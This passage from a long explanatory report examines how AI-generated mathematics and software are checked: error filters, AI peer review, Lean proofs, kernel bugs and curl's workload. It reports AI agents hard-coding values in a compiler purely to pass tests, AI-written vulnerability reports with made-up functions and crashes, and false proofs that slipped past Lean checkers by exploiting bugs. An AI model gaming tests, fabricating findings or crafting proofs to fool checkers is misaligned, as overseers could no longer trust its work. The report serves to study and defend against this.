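solutions on average. Suppose AI produces 1,000 solutions, of which 20 are right, and the tool may reject 5% of the right ones. On research problems from First Proof, a simple vote among repeated AI judgements rejected 36% of wrong solutions, and OSVerify rejected 58%. At those rates, experts who relied on the vote would read 647 solutions to find 19 right ones, or 34 for each. With OSVerify they would read 431, or about 23 for each.

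On average across three sets of problems, OSVerify left experts with 46% fewer wrong solutions than voting did, and 57% fewer once the researchers had further trained the step that judges errors. They used weak models to imitate problems that are too hard for the AI doing the checking. They chose the cut-off for rejection using the same solutions they measured the results on, so a 5% limit may not hold exactly on new problems.

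The researchers used the tool with stronger models on real papers. Experts confirmed that the mistakes it found in the 11 OpenAI manuscripts were real, but the main conclusions held after the proofs were revised. The tool, paired with a problem-solving system, also helped prove three open statements in the Langlands program, a large set of conjectures connecting number theory with other fields, and experts checked those proofs too.

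The saving is valuable, but experts in the example above still read more than 400 wrong solutions. If AI produced ten times as many solutions of the same quality, the experts would have 4,310 to read, far more than they started with.

### When stricter checks do not help

A better filter also can't improve on the candidates it receives. *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality* (Chen, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), a preregistered study from November, tested whether stricter checks lead an automated system to better discoveries. A small language model proposed rules for ordering jobs in a factory and for deciding how much computing a vehicle should pass to roadside stations.

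In each of 100 sessions per task, the model proposed 20 rules, and a program generated 20 random rules for comparison. Three filters, from lenient to strict, then screened the same proposals. Of the rules that passed each filter, the system chose the one that did best on practice data and tested it once on new data.

Making the filter stricter did not increase the model's lead over random rules by a statistically significant amount in the factory task. In the vehicle task the lead shrank from 0.10 to 0.06, so neither task showed a benefit from strict checking. The lenient and middle filters led to the same choice in 199 of the 200 sessions, because the rules that did best in practice had nearly always passed both.

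The strictest filter added a stress test with worst-case conditions. In the factory task, it changed the choice in 14 sessions and improved the result in 10. In the vehicle task, it changed the choice in 23 sessions and improved the result in one. In another of those 23 sessions, the test rejected a rule that would have scored 0.52 on the new data, and its replacement scored zero.

The supply of ideas seemed to matter more, at least in the factory task. The best random rule beat the model's best about half the time, and adding the random rules to the model's own would have improved the result. Adding them did not help in the vehicle task. Chen and colleagues thought of this comparison only after seeing the data, and they plan to test it properly.

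The practical lesson from these two findings is that a strict check can lose good work by rejecting it, and one-sided verification is meant to cap that loss. Neither finding means that science can do without better checking. The model had only about half a billion parameters, far fewer than the systems that research laboratories use. The experiment also did not involve false claims that look true, because the filters tested whether a rule would work within certain limits and a separate score already measured how good it was.

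### What people and AI each notice

Participants in AAAI's 2026 conference compared AI and human reviews of the same papers in a survey by Biswas and colleagues. The survey used a scale from −2 to 2 and received 5,834 responses. AI reviews scored better on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage, 0.67 points, in identifying technical errors. But respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own.

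Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found a problem that a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. The members who chose to respond may not be typical, but the results suggest that human and AI reviewers catch different problems more often than the same ones.

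In a test with 783 planted errors, the AI was weakest on those that concerned a paper's significance. It found 45% of them, compared with 76% of errors in technical correctness. The step that looked specifically at significance found 53% of the significance errors, but the system left some of these out of its final review. The reviews were also criticized in written comments for judging poorly whether a paper was new or important.

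Other comparisons differ on how much human and AI reviews overlap. In *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026), AI raised 139 of the 145 concerns that human reviewers had marked as major in 20 computer-architecture papers. It also made 4 to 54 comments per paper that matched nothing in the human reviews, and tended to rate problems as more severe than people did. Some of the extra comments may have been right, since human reviewers miss things too. By contrast, *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that people and AI mostly flagged different paragraphs. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the systems and papers differed, and reviewers could attach the same complaint about a missing experiment to different paragraphs.

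*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) asked 45 scientists to judge reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. In one case, only one reviewer, an AI, noticed that a paper described a device both as having no protective layer and as having a coating. In another, an expert answered an AI comment by pointing out that the goal might be to get closer to a certain accuracy, not to exceed it. Spotting the contradiction takes only careful reading, but the second judgement depends on knowing what people in the field are trying to do.

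The choice of AI system matters as much as the choice between AI and people. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers. The best systems found 71% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and 81% in the machine-learning papers. Two freely available models trained specifically to review machine-learning papers found less than 3% in either field and missed even blatant errors.

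Missing information is especially hard to catch. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI models and two commercial reviewing tools review the papers. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had made by deleting something from a paper. Deleting the statement that researchers excluded a fifth of their participants, for example, can leave every remaining sentence correct.

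Human referees who see only the text face the same difficulty, and so does anyone who reviews a research agent's paper without the agent's logs.

### Mistakes that checkers share

Using several different checkers helps more with finding errors than with voting on them. Together, Litvak's systems found 93 of the 100 errors, 22 more than the best one alone. Their misses were only partly correlated, so each system caught some errors that the others missed. Litvak did not count false alarms, though, and combining the systems' lists also combines their false alarms.

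Suppose three checkers each find 60 of 100 errors. They all find the same 45, and each finds 15 that the other two miss. An editor who investigates every report catches 90 errors, but one who acts only when at least two checkers agree catches 45, fewer than any checker finds alone. Requiring agreement also removes mistaken objections raised by only one checker, but judging each objection separately, as OSVerify does, can remove them without discarding real errors that only one checker found.

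Agreement among AI judges is also weaker evidence than it looks. Hossain and colleagues found that ten AI judges based on five smaller models provided as much information as 3.5 independent judges would. The three leading models discussed earlier made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated. Using leading models from different companies didn't help much. On one set of questions, their errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models from Google. Changing the style of the instructions made no difference on the same questions.

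These shared mistakes can lead to false conclusions. In one test, Hossain and colleagues used the ten judges to decide whether one set of answers was better than another. The difference was statistically significant in 79% of samples when they treated all the votes as independent, but in only 52% when they counted each question once.

Even a different kind of AI judge may not make independent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with a cheaper, faster kind of model that grades work against set criteria. The two kinds made correlated errors, and still did with each company's more advanced version. The language models repeated nearly all of the cheaper model's confident mistakes, even when told to watch for a weakness that the cheaper model's maker had warned about. Litvak may have found more variety partly because Litvak's systems searched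 whole papers, while these judges graded short pieces of work.

Searching in a different way may therefore be more useful than repeating a review. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* describes a paper that proved the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. Human readers missed a mistake in an early version, and 12 rounds of review with leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI also failed to catch it. A tool called OSVerify then found it. A thirteenth round of the same review would probably have missed the mistake too, though this is one case, reported by the tool's developers.

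## What computer-checked proofs settle and what they cost

A working proof assistant rejects any proof with a wrong step, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it, while human and AI reviewers can miss the error. But someone first has to write the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a person still has to confirm that the formal theorem is the one mathematicians had in mind.

### A statement, a proof and a kernel

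*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes Lean as the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. A theorem in Lean has a proof and a statement, which is code that expresses exactly what the theorem claims. Lean treats the statement as a type, much as a programming language treats "whole number" and "piece of text" as types. A proof of the statement is an expression of that type, so checking a proof means confirming that the expression has the right type.

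Authors rarely write out the whole expression. They write short commands, for example to simplify an equation or split a problem into cases, and Lean expands these into a complete proof. The software that expands them is large and may contain mistakes, but a smaller program, the kernel, then checks the complete proof. If the kernel is correct, mistakes elsewhere in Lean can block a valid proof but can't get an invalid one accepted.

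Every proof relies on axioms and earlier theorems. Most authors start from Mathlib, a shared library with nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions. Mathlib relies on three standard axioms. Authors can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Lean flags any theorem that depends on a "sorry".

The kernel can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Buzzard's Lean version makes this claim for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Although it looks right, this version is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement. The author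 has to correct it by adding the condition that a, b and c are positive.

Anyone who tried to prove the theorem would discover this mistake, because a false statement has no proof. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the author required c to be smaller than a. Then cⁿ is always smaller than aⁿ, so aⁿ + bⁿ can never equal cⁿ, and Lean would accept a proof of a few lines under the name "Fermat's Last Theorem".

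### From work-years to days

Formalization used to take an enormous amount of labour. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres, took about 20 work-years and runs to about 500,000 lines. That is roughly 100 lines per person per working day.

Much of the work of formalizing a proof goes into details that human readers fill in for themselves. Axiom (2026), a company that develops AI for mathematics, describes a short counting argument whose Lean version is 2,054 lines long and took 518 minutes to generate. A proof can grow far more when the background theory it needs has not been formalized. An OpenAI model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture in 18 pages, but the formal proof has 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The formal proof is that long mainly because it had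 to include a proof of a deep theorem that the paper could cite but Mathlib did not yet contain.

In 2026, AI systems took over most of this work. In March, the company Math, Inc. announced a formal proof of the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions. It had about 500,000 lines, as many as the Kepler proof, and later pruning cut it to about 200,000. Individual mathematicians can now formalize their own papers too. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes putting two joint papers into Lean within a month of first trying, in February. The task was still difficult then and the code was very poor, but by November the task was much easier and the code was much better.

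Taylor uses Lean partly to set checkpoints. A long paper on differential equations may have five or six largely separate parts that come together only at the end. If Lean has verified the first three, the author can try something riskier in the fourth without worrying about errors in the earlier parts.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Anthropic's project was the largest of those that announced a famous theorem in 2026. Andrew Wiles's original proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long. In 1993, two months into an intensive check, reviewers found a serious gap that took Wiles about a year to repair. Buzzard has led a project to formalize a more modern proof since 2024, funded until 2029.

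In August 2026, dozens of copies of Anthropic's model Claude formalized a 1990s version of the proof in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and sometimes suggested priorities, but wrote none of the mathematics. The finished proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code, more than five times as many lines as Mathlib.

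The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating. The successful run used a platform that kept a map of all the statements the proof needed. An agent could prove one statement by assuming the simpler ones below it, while other agents worked on those. Other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that on the last day, one agent approved a false lemma and another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about.

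If nobody had caught the error in the lemma, the agents would have wasted computing time trying to prove it, and the proof would have remained incomplete. But the error couldn't have made the final theorem false. In an ordinary chain of papers, a false intermediate result can support later ones for years.

Anthropic does not give a price. The successful run produced about six billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models write. At $50 per million tokens, for example, that output would cost $300,000, or about $10 per theorem. The text that the agents read, the failed attempts and the staff would add to that cost. By comparison, 20 work-years at $100,000 each would cost $2 million.

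Checking the result also takes a far more powerful computer than most mathematicians have on their desks. Buzzard's own ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and about 500 gigabytes of memory. Compiling the proof from scratch on a machine of that size takes 5 hours and 52 minutes, which is far less work than reading 13 million lines.

Smaller projects are cheaper. In three days, Anthropic researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's three primes theorem, which is about writing odd numbers as sums of three primes. In Epoch AI's tests, each successful attempt to find and formally prove an answer to an open Erdős problem cost between $47 and $1,384. But including failed attempts, Epoch AI spent more than $220,000 to solve five problems, or about $44,000 for each.

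### A correct proof that nobody can build on

Mathematicians already believed Fermat's Last Theorem, so its formal proof is valuable mainly for what they can do with it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, seven formalization experts (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) say they think the proof's code probably has little lasting value. They cite an earlier case in which Math, Inc. used AI to complete a formalization of the sphere-packing results that another team was working on. The team tried to clean up the AI-written code for eight dimensions, but found it easier to discard it and write a better version, still with a lot of help from AI.

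Anthropic published an assessment by Claude that describes similar problems in the Fermat code. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and about a fifth of the lines are copies. Many of the famous theorems in the proof appear only in the special cases needed for Fermat's Last Theorem, so a mathematician who wanted a general version would have to prove it separately.

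The code is also hard to maintain. Moving it to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib changed 26% of the proof files, and 19% needed individual repairs. A proof that compiled last year is still evidence that the theorem is true, but others can't easily build on it if it works only with old software.

These drawbacks matter less when a theorem is new and its truth is in doubt. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof showed that a solution can "blow up", or stop being smooth after a finite time. Avigad and colleagues call most of the written proof incomprehensible, but they have little doubt that the result is correct because a Lean proof came with it. Without the Lean proof, specialists might have spent years deciding whether to believe the result.

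### Four questions about AI-written Lean code

Buzzard recommends asking four questions before accepting that "the proof is checked in Lean". The first is whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper. OpenAI's October release included Lean code for 290 theorems, and in about 38 cases (13%) the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Buzzard has the impression that the company published before it had finished some of the formalizations.

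The theorems affected by these 38 mismatches may still be true, but the papers need the same checking as papers without any code. A reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" would trust it too much.

Someone who knows Lean can usually check a short formal statement against a paper quickly. This takes longer when Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, for example, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code. That code only states the conjecture and doesn't prove anything about it.

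Even a finished proof can leave people a lot to read, as the classification of finite simple groups shows. Simple groups are the building blocks of symmetry, somewhat as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. The theorem lists all the finite ones, including 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. Axiom announced a formal proof in 2026. The file containing the theorem's statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code, and about 5,600 of those lines hold the definitions that give the statement its meaning. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

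Buzzard considers the proof the best evidence that the definitions are right. If the code defined one sporadic group wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and could not be proved. But the proof would not expose an entry so broad that it included every finite simple group, because the theorem would then be trivially true. The experts who read the 5,600 lines therefore need to look mainly for definitions that include too much.

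The second question is whether the code compiles. Buzzard ran Anthropic's code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because AI-written code could in principle delete a user's files. Code that once compiled can also stop compiling. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes an AI-written website's check of 26 of its own Lean files against Buzzard's questions. Two no longer compiled with the current version of Lean, but small repairs fixed them without changing any statement.

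The third question is whether the code proves the theorem as stated. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows that an invalid proof can look valid. The company found that one of Lean's text functions gave different results depending on how Lean ran it, so the same tiny piece of text could be empty or contain a whole sentence. It used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and Lean's editor marked the proof as accepted.

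The fake proof used an extra axiom that trusts the output of compiled programs, so the kernel was not at fault. Lean's command for listing a theorem's axioms revealed this axiom. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and finished the repair within five days.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* advises users to treat unreviewed AI proofs as possibly malicious, even if nobody meant to deceive them. It recommends a tool, Comparator, for checking them. A person supplies a file with the intended statement, and Comparator checks that the submitted code proves exactly that statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes Lean's kernel again. Anthropic ran this check for Fermat's Last Theorem. If the person writes the statement incorrectly, however, Comparator will check the proof against the wrong theorem.

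The last test is whether the code exploits a bug in the kernel. Buzzard has no reason to expect the OpenAI proofs to fail any of these tests, but as of November nobody had applied all of them systematically.

In the website's audit, six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 descriptions on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. The *Annals of Mathematics* audit described earlier found that people make such mistakes too. Translation errors therefore seem much more common than kernel errors, though neither audit is large enough to give a precise rate.

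### The kernel bug of July 2026

The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, made with help from AI. It had no missing steps and Lean's kernel accepted it, but it was invalid (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*).

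The bug affected one complicated kind of type definition. To process it, the kernel built a simpler version of the type that left out parameters the data never used, so the kernel never checked what the author had supplied for them. An author could hide an invalid expression in one of those parameters and use it to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

The false proof also passed an earlier version of nanoda, an independent kernel written by another developer in another programming language. Nanoda did check the spot that Lean's kernel skipped, but that version had an unrelated bug, which its developer had fixed only a week before the Lean bug was reported. The proof used both bugs by putting an expression in that spot that the old nanoda would accept.

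Two checkers with unrelated errors protect well against accidents. But an author who can run both checkers can keep changing a false proof until both accept it, and AI makes that search easier. Kumar thinks the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after the report. They released a corrected version the same day and advised users to update nanoda as well, according to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). Kumar's publication had come three days before the report, and the bug existed before that. Even so, the correction was much faster than journal retractions, which often take years.

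Computer-checked proofs are also much easier to recheck than ordinary papers. When a journal retracts a paper, someone has to read each later paper to find out whether it still holds. After a kernel fix, users can run all their old proofs through the corrected kernel, which rejects any that depended on the bug. In this case ordinary proofs were not at risk, because an author could reach the bug only by sending a definition directly to the kernel, bypassing the part of Lean that would normally have caught it.

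AI helped find several other bugs that summer. Patrick Hulin had found one with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers fixed it on July 22, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used a cybersecurity model to find more bugs in the kernel. Nanoda caught all of these, and Lean's developers fixed them.

### Kernels with proofs of their own

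Testing can find bugs in a kernel but can't show that none remain. By October, Lean came with a kernel that has its own mathematical proof of correctness (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote the kernel, con-leche, and proved that it never accepts a contradiction, under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean. The proof gives everything the kernel accepts a meaning in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, so everything con-leche accepts is consistent if set theory is.

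Lean's official kernel checked this proof, so a bug in the kernel could have let it accept a false proof about con-leche. That would mislead users only if con-leche also had a real fault. The compiler, which turns con-leche's code into something a computer can run, could also introduce errors. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking procedure. A compiler bug that affected one version would be very unlikely to affect the other in the same way.

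The extra checking takes little time for most projects. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that mathematicians used it in November 2026 to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. There are now 36 checkers for Lean proofs, according to Breitner, who has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

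The size of proof libraries may become a bigger problem than bugs. One Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, and some mathematicians have proposed libraries of more than a billion. De Moura says the current method of running external checkers does not scale that far. At the speed of the Fermat build, a billion lines would take about 19 days on the same machine. Developers are working on ways to check only what has changed, so this looks like a matter of engineering and computing costs rather than a lasting limit.

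### When the formal proof takes another route

Even a perfect kernel checks only the formal proof, which may differ from the one in the paper. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) illustrate this with the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a proof that wrongly factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1, and asked for a Lean version. ChatGPT found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a proof that Lean accepted, although the proof it had been given was wrong.

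This happens because AI systems usually formalize a proof by writing Lean code and revising it until it compiles. Compiling doesn't show that the code follows the original argument. If that argument contains an error, the system can succeed only by departing from the argument.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper controls the derivatives of a function using four more derivatives of the input. The Lean version needs five, so it is weaker. To control two derivatives, for example, the paper's lemma uses six derivatives of the input and the Lean lemma uses seven. The paper and the code also prove different bounds on a term involving pressure, using different arguments.

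Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can be guaranteed to translate mathematical writing faithfully, because resolving every ambiguity in such writing is harder than the halting problem. That problem is to decide whether any given computer program will eventually stop, and no program can solve it in general. Their result covers all possible texts, so people can still compare a particular paper with a particular piece of code, as Bastounis and colleagues did. Similarly, mathematicians prove many theorems even though no program can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof.

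Their examples do not cast doubt on OpenAI's theorem. They accept that the Lean code shows it to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. If the final statement in Lean is right, the formal proof establishes the theorem, whatever its route. The version with five derivatives is evidently strong enough, because the code uses it to prove the theorem.

The differences matter to people who want to use something other than the final theorem. A researcher might cite the paper's lemma because a new argument needs exactly four extra derivatives. The Lean proof doesn't verify that version, so the researcher has to check the written proof or accept five. Students who learn a method from the paper may also rely on steps that the Lean proof doesn't verify. Bastounis and colleagues therefore want written proofs to go through ordinary peer review even when formal ones exist. That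 seems right for papers whose methods others will reuse, but less urgent when readers need only the result.

### How much is left to read

Once a formal proof exists, people no longer have to check its steps, but they still have to check what it proves. This work grows with the number of theorems and the number of new definitions they use, but not with the length of the proofs. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, has 13 million lines of proof but a one-line statement.

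Suppose an expert can check 100 lines of statements and definitions an hour. The 5,600 lines behind the classification of finite simple groups would take 56 hours. A thousand new theorems with 20-line statements would take 200 hours if they all used definitions that experts had already checked. If each theorem also needed 500 lines of new definitions, the total would be 5,200 hours. Ten times as many theorems would take 2,000 hours in the first case and 52,000 in the second.

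A shared library saves more human time than a faster proof writer does, because experts have to check each definition only once. But additions to a library also have to wait for review. Mathlib had more than 2,600 proposed changes open in mid-2026, and its rules require contributors to understand everything an AI has written for them. If AI systems produce new definitions faster than experts can review them, authors will have to either wait or build on definitions that nobody has checked.

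The number of people who can do this reading could grow quickly. Taylor, who had little programming experience, found that about ten hours of classes were enough to check whether papers had been formalized correctly. Authors could check the statements of their own theorems, but they might overlook an assumption that seems obvious to them.

AI can also help with the comparison. *FormaTheoria* (2026), a system working toward its own formalization of the finite simple groups, has a separate agent review each translation for common mistakes. It also reports a failure when the source is too ambiguous to translate. But the reviewing agent has to judge meaning, so it can make the same misinterpretation as the agent that wrote the translation. For every new theorem, someone still has to decide whether the formal statement expresses the theorem mathematicians care about.

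## Software: tests, code review and proof

Lean can check proofs about programs as well as theorems, but few programs come with a proof. Most programmers rely on tests, which run the code on chosen inputs, and on code review, in which someone else reads a change before the project accepts it.

### What each check can miss

The compression format Zstandard shows how tests differ from proofs. To unpack a file, a program builds lookup tables from lists of probabilities, and the format's official description includes three sample tables. Code that passes a test against all three may still get another one wrong. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes using AI to prove in Lean that every table the code produces has the right size and never sends the decoder to a row that doesn't exist.

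The proof covers tables that nobody has tried, but it establishes only the properties in the theorem. The theorem is about the contents of tables, so the proof couldn't show that the finished program ran ten times slower than the standard one.

Tests also become less informative when the code's author aims only to pass them. In 2026, Anthropic's AI agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a computer. According to de Moura's *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, the compiler contains fixed values that serve only to pass the tests.

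A reviewer could notice such a trick, but only by reading closely. De Moura gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that survived two years of code review and exposed the private communications of millions of people. De Moura also argues that people review less carefully when most AI-written code is good enough.

Some flaws escape all three checks unless someone thinks to look for them. An encryption program may always give the right answer but take slightly longer with some secret keys, which can help an attacker work out the key. Tests that compare answers won't catch this, and neither will a proof that the answers are right. Someone has to state and prove separately that the running time doesn't depend on the key.

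### How maintainers judged code that passed its tests

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, measured how often code passes its tests but fails review. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A solution passes if it makes certain failing tests succeed without breaking others. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The changes came from five models and addressed 95 problems in three projects.

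The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, without being told who or what had written each one. They accepted only 68%, so some of their rejections were probably a matter of taste. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by that 68%. If maintainers would accept 34% of a model's solutions, for example, the model scores 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests.

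Maintainers rejected changes for three main reasons: the change didn't properly fix the problem, it broke other code, or it was badly written, meaning wordy or out of line with the project's conventions. Bad writing is less serious than a failed fix, but the maintainers would have to maintain the code for years. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, many solutions went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality.

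The study doesn't show that AI was incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model got one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after review. The maintainers also lacked some of their usual automatic checks. But METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the rejection rate may be quite different for current models. METR found only weak evidence that maintainers' approval was rising more slowly than test scores, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that had led the field at their release. The benchmark has also become less useful. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that scores increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training.

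### More code, and more work for reviewers

The best experimental evidence on speed also comes from METR, but it is out of date. In early 2025, AI tools made experienced open-source developers take about 20% longer on their tasks, according to METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). METR started a larger experiment that August. The new data suggested that later models sped developers up, but some developers declined to take part or left some of their work out of the study. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that the true speed-up was probably larger than the measured one. That would happen if, for example, developers held back the tasks they most wanted to use AI for.

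Observational data also point to higher output. Epoch AI examined 7,524 accepted changes to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, from April 2025 to June 2026. It had AI models estimate how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by these estimates. The estimates don't measure how many defects the changes contain or how long reviewers spent on them.

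The evidence on quality is less encouraging, but also weaker. De Moura reports that Veracode, a company that sells code-security products, found that 45% of AI-generated code failed basic security tests, but there is no comparable figure for human-written code. In open-source projects, developers later rewrite or delete a larger share of agent-written code than of human-written code, though a rewrite may be an improvement rather than a repair. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026), which draws on a Linux Foundation report, links AI coding tools to more unfixed security weaknesses and more work keeping components up to date.

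These results conflict less than they seem to, because the people who save time are often not the people who do the checking. Suppose AI saves a contributor two hours on a change but the maintainer needs an extra 90 minutes to review it. The project saves half an hour overall, but the maintainer can now review fewer changes. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, reports a similar warning from authors at the ACM, a professional society for computing. They add that many projects lack reliable funding for maintenance.

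None of these studies follows a whole project from the first draft to a working release, so they can't establish how much faster AI delivers reliable software.

### curl and the false reports

The best-documented case of overload is curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet and runs in phones, cars and game consoles. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has regularly published figures on the security reports it receives. The sender of each report claims to have found a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit.

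In September 2025, curl was getting three or four reports a week, and most did not identify a real security problem. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) explains that assessing a report took between a few hours and several days, and usually involved several members of a seven-person team.

AI made it easy to send false vulnerability reports that looked professional. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines one that blamed a nonexistent function and included a made-up crash and debugging tool output. Someone still had to read the report and look for the function.

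Stenberg tried several ways to stop these reports, according to LWN, a news site for the Linux community. A form asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. curl banned people, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. curl also paid a bug bounty for real vulnerabilities, so people had little to lose by sending a weak report and might earn money. The project ended the bounty on February 1, 2026.

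When curl reopened its reporting system in March, the false reports had almost disappeared. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) estimates that 15–16% of the new reports described confirmed vulnerabilities, about the same share as in 2024, before the flood of AI reports. Many of the others described real bugs that weren't security problems. Ending the bounty may have helped, but maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend, which suggests that the AI tools also improved.

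### Too many true reports

Better reports did not reduce the workload. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl up 2026 summary* that by late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice as many as in 2025 and four to five times as many as in 2024. Good reports also take longer to assess than poor ones, because the team has to work out whether an attacker could exploit the problem.

Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of October 24, 2026 that about ten reports arrived each day during one week in October. If each took four hours to assess, the work would take about 40 hours a day, enough to occupy five people working eight-hour days. At the September 2025 rate, assessing reports would have taken about 14 hours a week.

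Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches important open-source projects for vulnerabilities, sent curl 45 findings on November 5. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the curl team's verdicts.

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner's precision was therefore 11% for vulnerabilities but 91% for problems of any kind. The change recommended in the completely wrong finding would have created the vulnerability that the finding described. The team had recently adopted a stricter definition of a vulnerability, so the 11% isn't fully comparable with earlier rates.

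Many of the real problems hardly matter, because AI tools test combinations of curl's options that no user is likely to choose and report whatever goes wrong. But the team can't ignore reports just because AI helped to write them, since some describe flaws that could harm users. If the team refuses to register a real vulnerability, someone else can register it on appeal.

In late October, curl began handling all but the most serious reports in public, so that outsiders could help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, concedes that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users get the fix. The change did attract help. In his weekly email of November 21, Stenberg wrote that the project had accepted code from more than 200 people in 2026, a record, and that some of the newcomers were fixing the reported bugs.

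Many of these contributors use AI too, and their changes also need review. Stenberg suspects that some of them don't understand the code their agents have written. The project now limits each contributor to two open proposed changes at a time, and Stenberg now spends more time reviewing other people's work.

### Finding flaws faster than repairing them

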